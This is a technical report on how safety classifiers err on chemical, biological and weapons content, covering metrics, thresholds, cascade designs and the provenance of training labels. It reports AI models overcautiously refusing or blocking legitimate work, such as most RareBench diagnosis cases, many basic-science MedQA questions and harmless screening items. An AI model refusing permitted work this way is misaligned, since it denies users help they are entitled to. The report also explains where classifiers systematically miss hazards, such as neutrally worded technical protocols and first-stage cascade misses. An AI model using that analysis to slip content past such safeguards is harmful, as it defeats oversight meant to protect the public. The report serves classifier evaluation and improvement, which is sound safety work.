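# Error analyses of safety classifiers on chemical, biological and weapons content

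## What safety classifiers do and how their errors are counted

A safety classifier is a model that reads users' requests to an AI system, or the system's responses, and decides whether they violate a safety policy. Companies use these classifiers with chatbots and AI agents to block harmful content, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A classifier can miss hazardous content by passing it as safe, or raise a false alarm by flagging harmless content. Some misses on weapons content may occur because people without technical expertise labeled the training data. Estimating how many misses have this cause requires counting the misses first, and that count depends heavily on how the test is designed.

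### Inputs, outputs and placement

The policy is usually a taxonomy, a list of harm categories with definitions. Llama Guard 4, a classifier that Meta released in April 2025, has fourteen categories. Category S9, "Indiscriminate Weapons", covers content that enables the creation of CBRN weapons or high-yield explosives. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the classifier judges a user's request by itself and an answer in the context of the request. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and adds the codes of the violated categories if the content is unsafe.

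OpenAI's moderation service for developers returns an overall flag, a flag for each of thirteen categories, and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. None of the categories is specific to CBRN content. The closest is "illicit/violent", which covers advice on illicit acts that also refers to violence or to procuring a weapon. A technical question about a pathogen that mentions no crime or weapon does not clearly fit that definition.

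A classifier can check the requests going into the main model, the answers coming out, or both. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, an input filter stops a bad request early and avoids running the main model, while an output filter catches harmful answers to innocent-looking requests. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, which reproduces text from Meta's model card, adds that an output filter lets the main model respond to an unsafe request, and if the response is safe, it doesn't need to be blocked. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised the overall refusal rate more.

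Flagged content is not always blocked. OpenAI tells developers to treat its classifier scores as signals for their own policy, such as sending a conversation to human review. It also warns that a polite refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful topic.

### Three families of classifier

Moderation APIs are safety classifiers that companies offer as online services. A developer sends text and gets scores back, without access to the model. OpenAI's omni-moderation is the best-known example. OpenAI keeps upgrading the underlying model, so it warns that rules based on the scores may need recalibration.

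Guard models are language models that developers fine-tune as safety classifiers and usually release for others to run. Examples include Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. Some newer ones, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, use a written policy supplied when the model is run instead of a fixed taxonomy.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, trains its constitutional classifiers on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is and isn't allowed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The first version used separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, while the later one judges outputs in the context of the whole exchange.

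Outsiders can test moderation APIs and guard models directly, but constitutional classifiers are harder to test because Anthropic runs them around its own models and does not offer them separately. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which compared 33 systems from 17 developers, left them out for this reason.

Large deployments often chain classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade in which a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes whatever it flags to a more accurate classifier that uses more. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a similar arrangement, in which small, fast classifiers select what a slower reasoning model reads. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute and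 goes unnoticed by the user, but a miss is final because the item never reaches the better classifier. Error rates for a single stage are therefore a poor measure of how the whole system performs.

### Blocks and refusals

A user who gets no answer to a question usually cannot tell whether the model declined, which is a refusal, or a classifier intervened, which is a block. The two need different fixes, because retraining the model does not correct an over-sensitive classifier.

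Anthropic's interface for developers returns the same stop reason, "refusal", for both a classifier block and a refusal by the model (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). A second field can name the classifier that fired, such as "bio" for biology, but it is sometimes empty. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* adds that a block can arrive before any output or partway through an answer.

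In an outside test from July 2026, *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 and three other models on eight biomedical benchmarks. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 99.4% of the cases in RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis. The earlier Claude Opus 4.8 refused 0.4% of the MedQA questions and none of the RareBench cases. The researchers counted a refusal whenever the stop reason indicated one or the text matched a list of typical refusal phrases, so their figures don't separate blocks by the classifier from refusals by the model. They had expected blocked questions to pass to Opus 4.8, as Anthropic's release documentation described, and were puzzled that all 1,945 refused items were still labelled as Fable 5's. According to the guide by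 Bricken and colleagues, the switch to Opus 4.8 happens only when the developer asks for it in each call, which probably explains the labels.

Most of these refusals were probably blocks. Of 305 refused text questions in MedXpertQA, a specialist exam benchmark, 266 returned no text, and Bricken and colleagues describe the safeguards as deliberately conservative. But the published counts are not enough to confirm this, and they go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update in August that cut biology-related fallbacks, meaning switches to a less capable model, by about 85% in the company's testing.

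*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's own apps automatically rerouted flagged prompts from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, and that the coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event. Evaluators who looked only at the answers could credit Fable 5 with answers that Opus 4.8 wrote.

Refusals also distort tests in which a general-purpose model acts as the classifier. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked several models to screen 100 stand-ins for toxin sequences and 100 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to screen 57 of the toxin items and 37 of the harmless ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 declined 71 and 18, respectively. Neither error rate counts the declined items, so Sonnet 5's published detection rate is based only on the 43 toxin items it screened, which are not a random selection.

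For a related reason, Waibl and colleagues object to scoring classifiers on benchmarks such as HarmBench, which were built to test whether a model refuses unsafe requests. Many of their prompts were tuned against a particular model, so a classifier's score partly reflects that model.

### The error measures and a worked example

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of hazardous items that the classifier flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are hazardous. The detection and false-alarm rates are each calculated from only one kind of item, so they stay the same when the mix of hazardous and harmless items changes. Precision depends on that mix and falls sharply when hazardous items are rare.

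Suppose a service handles 10 million messages, of which 100 are hazardous, and its classifier has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

The classifier catches 90 of the 100 hazards, misses 10, and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is therefore just under 0.9%. Catching all 100 hazards would raise precision only to about 1%. Halving the false-alarm rate instead, to the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic reported on harmless queries for its newer system, would raise precision to about 1.8%. Accuracy is useless as a measure here because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time.

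Nobody running a live service knows the figure of 100, because hazardous messages that pass unflagged sit among millions of others that no human reads. An operator can observe the share of traffic that gets flagged, and when hazards are this rare, that share is a good estimate of the false-alarm rate. It gives almost no information about misses, so detection rates have to come from test sets in which somebody has already decided which items are hazardous.

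Test sets have a far higher share of hazardous items than real traffic, and the share varies from one set to the next. Artificial Analysis ranks classifiers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over three sets. In one of them, ToxicChat, about 7% of the prompts are toxic, while in another, XSTest, 200 of 450 are unsafe. Because of this difference, a hypothetical classifier with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 94% on XSTest and about 58% on ToxicChat. Averages over harm categories also don't show how a classifier performs on any one category. The model card text for Llama Guard 4 reports detection rates from 41% to 69% and false-alarm rates from 3% to 11% across four kinds of input, but gives no figure for weapons alone.

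### Thresholds and AUC

A classifier that produces a score flags content that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more hazards but raises more false alarms. Guard models conventionally use 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, tried other values and found that F1 for ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B peaked at around 0.1. Some of a guard model's misses may therefore be due to its threshold, and lowering it could remove them without better training labels.

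Some users cannot adjust the threshold. A software wrapper for Llama Guard 3, documented in Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard*, returns the verdict and the category codes but no score. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a guard model that begins every output with "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of that first token serves as a score, so users can adjust the threshold.

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set the false-alarm rate first. They choose a threshold at which the classifier flags 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then test how well the system holds up at that threshold.

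AUC is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate at every threshold, so it doesn't depend on choosing one. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hazardous item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. AUC can be badly misleading for a rare hazard, because classifiers with the same AUC can have very different detection rates when false alarms are kept low. Suppose one classifier scores 90% of hazards above every harmless item and scatters the other 10% at random among the harmless ones. Its AUC is 0.95, and at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% it detects about 90% of hazards. If a second classifier's scores for hazardous and harmless items form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, also with an AUC of 0.95, it detects about 22% of hazards at the same false-alarm rate.

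OpenAI instead reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how common each kind of content is in the test data. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives 0.725 for "illicit/violent", the fourth lowest of the thirteen categories, and 0.950 for sexual content. Some of that gap could come from differences in how common the two kinds of content were.

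### What small tests can show

Tests on weapons content are often small, so the detection rates they produce are imprecise. If a classifier detects 88 of 100 hazardous prompts, the 95% interval for its true detection rate runs from about 80% to 93%. If another detects 25 of 33, the interval runs from about 59% to 87%. (These are Wilson intervals, the method that Okonkwo and colleagues use for their percentages.) These results are not enough to conclude that one classifier is better than the other, even though the observed rates are 88% and 76%. A classifier that detects all 100 of 100 prompts could still have a true miss rate of nearly 4%.

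The problem is worse for false alarms because the rates of interest are so low. The input test by Waibl and colleagues has 100 prompts for each harm category, including CBRN, and 300 harmless prompts. A classifier that flagged none of the 300 could still have a false-alarm rate of about 1.3%, more than ten times the 0.1% in the worked example. On 10 million messages, a rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 false alarms, and a rate of 1.3% would produce 130,000. The intervals also account only for random sampling error, not for wrong test labels (the judgments that the evaluation treats as correct) or for test prompts unlike those that real users write.

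### Why weapons content is unusual

The same arithmetic applies to spam and hate-speech filters, but they have far more examples of harmful content to learn from. Weapons content is rare, so live traffic supplies few examples, and most related content is legitimate science. Much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves research and medicine as well as weapons. The biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 targets lab methods and molecular mechanisms, which biologists also work with every day. Okonkwo and colleagues found that 92.3% of the refused MedQA questions came from the preclinical, basic-science part of the exam, compared with 45.1% of the answered ones.

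Waibl and colleagues restrict access to their datasets because, they say, genuinely harmful instructions should not circulate publicly. An uncensored language model wrote the harmful answers in their output test, and one author reviewed 20 of the 100 pairs in each harm category. For their input test, they kept only unambiguous prompts, so the test provides little evidence about the dual-use cases that are hard to classify.

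They did not check whether the harmful answers were factually correct, which was outside their expertise, and they argue that a classifier should recognize harmful intent and type of content, not audit facts. This approach works well enough for threats or sexual content but less well for weapons. An openly malicious text with incorrect chemistry may be of little use to anyone, while a correct protocol in neutral textbook prose may be very useful. Telling them apart requires a reader trained in the field.

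## Who labeled the training data

Some of the people known to have labeled training data for safety classifiers were employees with months of practice in applying a safety policy. Most of the known labelers were not scientists, and many were not crowdworkers. For several newer classifiers, a language model generated some of the labels.

The term "crowd-labeled" is ambiguous because one group can supply the text and another can judge it. Crowdworkers may have written the prompts or decided which ones were unsafe. A developer may have trained its own annotators to apply its policy without requiring scientific knowledge, or a language model may have assigned the labels, with people checking some of them.

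A crowd label is any label from an annotator without training in the relevant technical field, even an experienced in-house annotator. An expert label comes from someone trained in the relevant science or in weapons control. None of the developers in the table below is known to have used expert labels for its weapons examples.

Crowd workers without technical training who try to elicit weapons advice will probably name the weapon. A dataset of their prompts therefore contains few questions in a specialist's wording, even if its labels are accurate.

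### Early classifiers and datasets

OpenAI trained its 2022 moderation model partly on real messages from its own service. According to *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the team drew a random sample of traffic, masked personal details and scored the messages with the latest version of the classifier. Annotators then labeled a mix of random messages, high-scoring ones, and ones scoring near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. GPT-3 wrote extra examples for rare categories such as self-harm.

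External annotators labeled the data, and OpenAI's auditors checked the labels. For each category, the auditors reviewed ten samples that annotators had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%. OpenAI also held regular sessions to discuss cases where annotators and auditors disagreed, then made the instructions more precise.

None of this effort targeted weapons. The taxonomy had five main categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. A calmly worded request for help with a nerve agent fits none of them, since the violence category covered only depictions of physical violence and support for it. The method of choosing messages captured up to 22 times as many undesired samples as random selection, but it was unlikely to find such requests because it relied on scores for categories the classifier already had.

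Markov and colleagues also had GPT-3 write harmful and harmless texts, and labeled each text by which kind they had asked for, without checking it. When they added twice as many of these texts as they had properly labeled examples, the classifier got worse.

Several later datasets reuse prompts that crowdworkers wrote for Anthropic. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes about 40,000 attempts to make a language model respond harmfully. Meta took the prompts for its first Llama Guard classifier from this source (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023). It kept only the first message of each conversation and used its own Llama models to generate new answers, some compliant and some refusing. Meta's "expert, in-house red team" then labeled each prompt and answer as safe or unsafe and assigned each a category.

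Crowdworkers wrote the training prompts for the first Llama Guard, but red-teamers on Meta's staff set the labels. Red-teamers specialize in provoking bad behavior from models, and Inan and colleagues do not say whether any of these labelers had studied chemistry or biology. Meta's model card for *llamaguard-7b* also describes the labeling as in-house. It lists prompts from Meta's own red-teaming as well, which Inan and colleagues do not mention.

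Very few of the labeled examples concerned weapons. The category "Guns & Illegal Weapons" contained 166 of the 13,997 prompts (1.2%) and 222 of the answers (1.6%). Meta set aside a quarter of the data for evaluation, which left roughly 125 prompts and 167 answers for training. The category combines firearms with explosives, biological agents and chemical weapons, so the number of CBRN examples is unknown and probably much smaller. With so few examples, the classifier could have missed weapons content even if every label had been correct.

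*BeaverTails* (2023) is the clearest case of crowdworkers setting the labels. They judged question-answer pairs against 14 harm categories, and these judgments determined whether a pair counted as safe. In the first release, 30,207 pairs received one judgment each. The larger release has 99,734 distinct pairs with an average of 3.34 judgments each. Several judgments per pair help correct careless mistakes, but they are less useful if none of the crowdworkers understands the chemistry.

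Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023, wrote the harmful answers, according to *Representation Noising* (2024). Such a model probably produced few correct technical instructions, so crowdworkers had few to label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) lists the 14 categories, one of which combines weapons with drug abuse and banned substances, so the number of weapons examples is unclear.

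Trained annotators who were not scientists labeled NVIDIA's Aegis dataset. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of twelve annotators over three months. Four had engineering backgrounds and specialized in data analysis and collection, gaming, and robotics. The other eight had creative writing backgrounds, and their specializations included linguistics, photography and film. The prompts came from Anthropic's public data on harmlessness, and a Mistral model generated the answers.

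At least three people labeled each item, and two quality-assurance staff audited 10–15% of the data. Annotators attended group training every two weeks and had time set aside to correct their own work. They agreed about 74% of the time. The category "Guns/Illegal Weapons" has 516 of the roughly 26,000 labels, or about 2%.

These annotators were instructed to judge tone, context and the speaker's intent, and one of the cues was "does the text make you feel uncomfortable". They could look up unfamiliar words in a dictionary or online. This is sensible advice for insults and threats, but it is much less helpful for a laboratory protocol, which has no emotional tone and can be hard to assess even for a reader who has looked up every term.

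Annotators who were still unsure could choose "Needs Caution", and 3,461 items received that label. NVIDIA then trained two versions of Llama Guard on the data, a "defensive" version that treated these items as unsafe and a "permissive" version that treated them as safe. An annotator who could not tell whether a technical passage was dangerous would have followed the rules by choosing "Needs Caution", and the permissive version would have learned to treat the passage as safe. Ghosh and colleagues do not report how many of the uncertain items were about weapons.

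By 2024, developers were also generating much of the training text. *WildGuard* (2024) describes a dataset of 86,759 training items from four sources: synthetic adversarial prompts, synthetic direct requests, real conversations between users and models, and existing data written by annotators. GPT-4 assigned many of the labels. For weapons content, whether its labels were better than a crowdworker's would have been depends on how accurate it was on chemistry and biology and how well its labels followed the policy.

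### Classifiers in current use

Llama Guard 3 reuses the English training data from the first Llama Guard. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* reports that the company also collected human and synthetic data for new categories, other languages and tool use. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Llama 3 labeled the answers in the newly generated data. Human annotators and Llama 3 then helped clean the collected samples.

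Meta found prompts especially hard to label, for both people and models. Human labels were slightly better than Llama 3's, particularly on borderline prompts. That comparison covers all categories together, so the human advantage may not hold for weapons, where borderline cases often depend on technical knowledge.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* mentions no subject-matter experts in its account of how Meta labeled the data for Llama Guard 3, though Meta used such experts for other work. Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored the plans in a separate study of whether Llama 3 helped people plan chemical or biological attacks. Other experts helped build risk taxonomies for red-teaming.

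Llama Guard 4's training data combines the data of two Llama Guard 3 models, one for text and one for images. Meta's model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, lists two additions: examples with several images, and multilingual data, some of it written by "expert human annotators". Their expertise was probably in languages, since the card mentions them only in connection with languages. NVIDIA's card for the copy it hosts, also titled *Llama Guard 4 12B*, gives the labeling method as "Human". That description is incomplete if the Llama Guard 3 data includes the labels that Llama 3 assigned.

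Other developers hire annotation companies. IBM trained Granite Guardian partly on 7,000 pairs of prompts and responses, again with prompts from Anthropic's public data. *Granite Guardian* (2024) reports that a contractor, DataForce, recruited a diverse group of paid annotators to label the pairs. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a more selective process for the GuardZoo dataset. Its core team of 20–30 long-term annotators studied the taxonomy, completed trial annotations and passed a qualifying exam before starting work. The exam tested their ability to apply the taxonomy, which is a different skill from recognizing a dangerous protocol.

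Google's ShieldGemma relies heavily on model-written training text. *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu et al., 2024) describes a pipeline for generating varied examples, and human raters labeled a selection of them.

No public account identifies who labeled the data for OpenAI's omni-moderation, the successor to the 2022 model, or how many of its examples concern weapons. The 2022 procedure may no longer apply, since the taxonomy has changed and now includes "illicit/violent". The composition of the training data for gpt-oss-safeguard is also unclear.

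In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team acknowledges that its training data, partly human-annotated and partly synthetic, contains labeling errors. To find doubtful cases, the team split the data into two parts. It trained models on one part using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that some became stricter than others, and applied them to the other part. When the models disagreed about an item, the team labeled it "controversial". It also used model predictions to reduce labeling errors, a step called label distillation.

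OpenAI used a similar split in 2022 to find mislabeled examples, but had people audit a sample of the items where a model disagreed with the existing label. Both methods are good at finding labels that conflict with the rest of the data but poor at finding mistakes that annotators make consistently. If annotators always mark neutral technical text as safe, models trained on their labels will tend to agree, and no conflict will appear.

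NVIDIA's newest safety model also combines human and synthetic data. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) report in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* that in-house annotators labeled the examples that contain images, and had written some of the prompts themselves. One annotator judged each item, and a quality check and an audit of 10% of the labels followed. Aegis used at least three annotators per item.

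The rest of the Nemotron data comes from public datasets and language models. NVIDIA generated mainly refusals and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, although it uses synthetic examples for harms that are scarce, legally restricted or unsafe for annotators to write about, which would seem to include CBRN content. Singh and colleagues don't report how many examples involve weapons.

Mistral's Shieldstral reuses existing data on a much larger scale. Its developers converted about 54.1 million examples to a single format, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*. They applied strict standards to targeted manipulation, moderate standards to general safety data and lenient ones to the quality of responses. Mistral then merged the original model with one version tuned on public data and another tuned on generated data. People almost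 certainly reviewed no more than a small fraction of the examples, so Shieldstral presumably inherits many judgments from the people or models that labeled the source datasets.

### Provenance by classifier

The table includes the datasets BeaverTails and Aegis because developers train classifiers on them. "Unknown" means no public figure or description has been identified.

| Classifier or dataset | Source of the text | Who or what set the labels | Place of weapons in the taxonomy | Weapons examples |
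|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation (2022) | OpenAI's traffic, public text, GPT-3 | External annotators, with audits by OpenAI staff | No category | No count |
| Llama Guard | Crowdworkers (prompts), Llama models (answers) | Meta's in-house red team | "Guns & Illegal Weapons" | 166 prompts, 222 answers, including guns |
| BeaverTails | Existing prompts, answers by Alpaca-7B | Crowdworkers | Combined with drugs and banned substances | Unknown for weapons alone |
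| Aegis | Crowdworkers (prompts), a Mistral model (answers) | About 12 trained annotators, none described as a scientist | "Guns/Illegal Weapons" | 516, including guns |
| WildGuard | Language models, real users, annotators | Partly GPT-4 | No separate category | No count |
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard's data, new human and synthetic data | Meta's red team, other annotators, Llama 3 | "Indiscriminate Weapons" | Unknown |
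| ShieldGemma | Mostly language models | Human raters | Part of "dangerous content" | Unknown |
| omni-moderation | Unknown | Unknown | Part of "illicit/violent" | Unknown |
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama Guard 3's data, new images and languages | Probably as for Llama Guard 3, with additional annotators | "Indiscriminate Weapons" | Unknown |
| Qwen3Guard | Human and synthetic data | Human annotators and models | Part of "violent" | Unknown |
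| gpt-oss-safeguard | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on the user's policy | Unknown |
| Nemotron 3.5 | Annotators, public datasets, language models | In-house annotators for images, mixed for the rest | "Guns and Illegal Weapons" | Unknown |
| Shieldstral | Public and generated data | Mostly inherited from the sources | Depends on the user's policy | Unknown |

BeaverTails is the only dataset documented as labeled mainly by crowdworkers. If trained annotators without a scientific background count as crowdworkers, Aegis also qualifies, and the first Llama Guard may too. Most classifiers in current use have too little documentation to determine what share of their weapons labels came from people.

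### What the weapons categories asked for

Annotators label content according to the definitions they receive. Llama Guard 3 and 4 use a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, and *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024) gives the same definitions for the image model. The "Indiscriminate Weapons" category covers responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse the creation of indiscriminate weapons". Its definition gives one example of each type of weapon, such as nerve gas or anthrax.

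This definition is more specific to CBRN weapons than the others in the table, but it has no criteria for what would "enable" the creation of a weapon, which is the hardest decision for an annotator. To judge whether a paragraph about growing bacteria does so, an annotator needs to know what else the work would require and whether the paragraph supplies a difficult step. The definition also mentions only the creation of weapons, whereas the first Llama Guard's category included acquiring and using them. Firearms moved to a different category, "Non-Violent Crimes", so they at least can't dominate the weapons examples.

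The first Llama Guard's category depends more on criminal purpose. It covers statements that encourage, condone or could help with "specific crimes" involving guns or illegal weapons, and its examples include biological agents and chemical weapons. Aegis gave its annotators the same definition. The policy text that NVIDIA used in training prohibits help with weapons crimes, "especially when the person indicates that they may act on the information provided". An annotator has little reason to apply this rule to a question with no stated purpose.

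That policy is more precise about drugs than about weapons. It permits information on how controlled substances are manufactured, as long as the text is not detailed enough to serve as step-by-step instructions. Annotators could apply this test without knowing much chemistry, at least in simple cases. The weapons category prohibits instructions for creating or using biological and chemical weapons, but does not define how detailed general science must be to count as instructions.

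*BingoGuard* (2025) rates the severity of weapons content partly by its attitude toward the weapons. The lowest level includes toy weapons and the safe, legal use of licensed ones. General discussion of indiscriminate weapons and instructions that are not actionable rank higher. One entry at the most severe level covers instructions for creating prohibited weapons that also "have a positive and encouraging attitude for those weapons". Another lists promotions and detailed instructions together. An annotator who followed this wording closely could rate a correct, neutrally written protocol as less severe than an enthusiastic but less useful text.

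Broader categories give even less guidance. ShieldGemma's "dangerous content" ranges from building firearms to instructions for suicide. BeaverTails combines weapons with drugs, and GuardZoo has a category called "Physical Harm, Weapons, & Drugs" with 1,758 examples, or 16.5% of the unsafe items that belong to only one category. That is many more than Llama Guard's 166 prompts, but the count doesn't measure CBRN coverage, because a developer could fill such a category with examples about drugs and handguns and include none about pathogens.

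Nemotron 3.5 keeps the category name "Guns and Illegal Weapons" from the Aegis taxonomy. Its default instructions list this name without a definition, so whether the model puts a biology question in that category depends on its training. A developer can supply a more detailed policy instead.

Shieldstral, like gpt-oss-safeguard, has no fixed list of harms. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* explains that users describe in ordinary language what they want to detect. A biosecurity specialist could therefore write the weapons policy for either model. But the specialist could pass on their knowledge only through the policy's wording, and the model would still need enough knowledge of biology to recognize a technical passage that violates the policy.

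## How a labeling mistake becomes a missed hazard

A labeling mistake becomes a missed hazard when an annotator marks a hazardous text as safe, a vote among annotators fails to correct the label, and the trained classifier then gives similar texts low scores. The damage depends on which hazards the annotators get wrong. Lowering the classifier's threshold repairs it if they miss the same share of every kind of hazard, but no threshold repairs it if they mostly miss technical text.

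### Judging a text by its wording

An annotator who can't follow the chemistry or biology in a text has to judge it by its wording. A fluent laboratory protocol contains no threat and may not name a weapon, so the annotator marks it safe. Conversely, an annotator who knows anthrax only as a weapon may mark a harmless question about how the anthrax vaccine works as unsafe.

*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a guard model for finance, medicine and law, gives the example of a prompt that asks for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In banking, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the prompt asks for help with misrepresentation, but a reader who doesn't know the term has little reason to object.

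Checking whether a scientific text would work is slow, even for specialists. In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had three PhD candidates rate AI answers to 173 high-risk scientific questions, which took an average of 1.47 hours per item. Crowdworkers usually have far less time. In *MetaHarm*, Jo and Wojcieszak (2025) paid crowdworkers to label YouTube videos in batches of 25, and the median batch took about 18 minutes, or 44 seconds per video. At that pace, an annotator could do little more than scan a protocol for familiar words.

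### Why majority voting can make it worse

Developers often collect three labels per text and keep the majority label. Suppose each annotator recognizes a certain kind of hazard with probability p, independently of the others. The majority recognizes it if all three or exactly two annotators do, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). With p = 0.7, this probability is 0.784, so the majority is more reliable than a single annotator. With p = 0.4, it is 0.352, so the majority is less reliable. The two are equally reliable at p = 0.5. Below that, adding more annotators makes the majority even less likely to recognize the hazard. With five annotators and p = 0.4, the probability falls to 0.317.

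Overall figures can hide this. Suppose half the hazards are openly worded, with p = 0.9, and half are technical, with p = 0.4. Moving from a single annotator to a majority of three raises recognition of the openly worded hazards from 90% to 97% but lowers recognition of the technical ones from 40% to 35%. Overall recognition still rises slightly, from 65% to 66%.

Annotators with the same background and instructions probably don't make independent mistakes. If they all made the same mistakes, their vote would be only as accurate as a single annotator, and they would agree on every label. A quality check based on agreement would then detect none of the mistakes.

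Marking a text unsafe if any of the three annotators does so would raise recognition of technical hazards from 40% to 78.4%. But if each annotator wrongly marks 5% of harmless texts, this rule would mislabel 14% of them, compared with under 1% for a majority vote. Sending split votes to an expert would avoid most of those mistakes, but the expert would not see the 22% of technical hazards that all three annotators miss.

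Some research teams discard texts that their labelers disagree on. For *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), four experts labeled 600 posts about substance use, and 455 remained after the team removed those without a majority label. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it probably removes many of the hardest cases. A classifier trained on the remaining texts has few hard cases to learn from, and a test built from those texts is too easy.

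Small expert panels can also miss a minority view. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, asked experts to review student projects for possible misuse. Two of eight wanted to stop a project that used insects to carry protective viruses to crops. The researchers calculated that a random panel of five, the minimum under US policy, would have a 23.7% chance of including nobody who held that view. For a project that one of eight wanted to stop, the chance was 51.3%.

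### What the classifier learns

Let h(x) be the probability that a text x is hazardous. It can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 because the wording doesn't always show whether a text is hazardous. If a short request has h = 0.5, for instance, half of the requests like it are hazardous. Suppose annotators mislabel hazards as safe at a rate r and never mark harmless text unsafe. A text then gets an unsafe label only if it is hazardous and the annotators recognize it, which has probability (1 − r)h(x). A classifier trained on enough of these labels learns this probability.

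Three annotators with p = 0.4 give r = 0.648. No score can exceed 0.352, so a threshold of 0.5 flags nothing. But every score has shrunk by the same factor, so the texts are still in the right order. A threshold of 0.176 (0.352 × 0.5) therefore gives the same decisions that 0.5 would have given with correct labels.

*Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys methods for data in which only some of the positive examples are labeled. It explains that if positives go unlabeled at a constant rate r, the ranking of examples stays the same, and dividing the scores by 1 − r recovers the true probabilities. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on gamma-ray astronomy, reports that AUC is also unaffected and that the only difficulty is finding the right threshold.

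The labels alone aren't enough to calculate r. If 352 of 10,000 texts have unsafe labels, there could be 352 hazards and no mistakes, or 1,000 hazards of which the annotators missed 648. An expert would have to relabel a sample to find out.

The problem becomes much harder if r depends on the text. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) gives a formula for this case that also allows for annotators marking harmless text unsafe, at a rate q(x). The learned score is then (1 − r(x))h(x) + q(x)(1 − h(x)). The table applies this formula to three invented texts.

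| Text | h | r | q | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical hazard in neutral wording | 0.95 | 0.648 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Plain request with an unclear purpose | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Almost certainly harmless question that names a pathogen | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.41 |

The technical text is by far the most dangerous and gets the lowest score. Any threshold low enough to flag it also flags the other two, so changing the threshold can't fix the ranking. The technical text would rank above the plain request only if r fell below about 0.53, which would require each of the three annotators to recognize such hazards about 48% of the time, up from 40%.

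Not every text-dependent mistake has this effect. Menon and colleagues prove that the order stays the same if, roughly, annotators make more mistakes the closer h is to 0.5. They consider this a reasonable model of human annotation, since annotators should make more mistakes on harder cases. Bekker and Davis describe a similar condition, in which annotators miss more of the hazards that resemble harmless text.

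Both conditions fail when a chemist would understand a text but the annotator doesn't. The technical hazard in the table has h = 0.95, so it isn't truly ambiguous, yet annotators mislabel it more often than the request with h = 0.5. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, note that labeled examples can be the ones that are "more obviously positive". For weapons content, how obvious a positive example is depends on the annotator's training.

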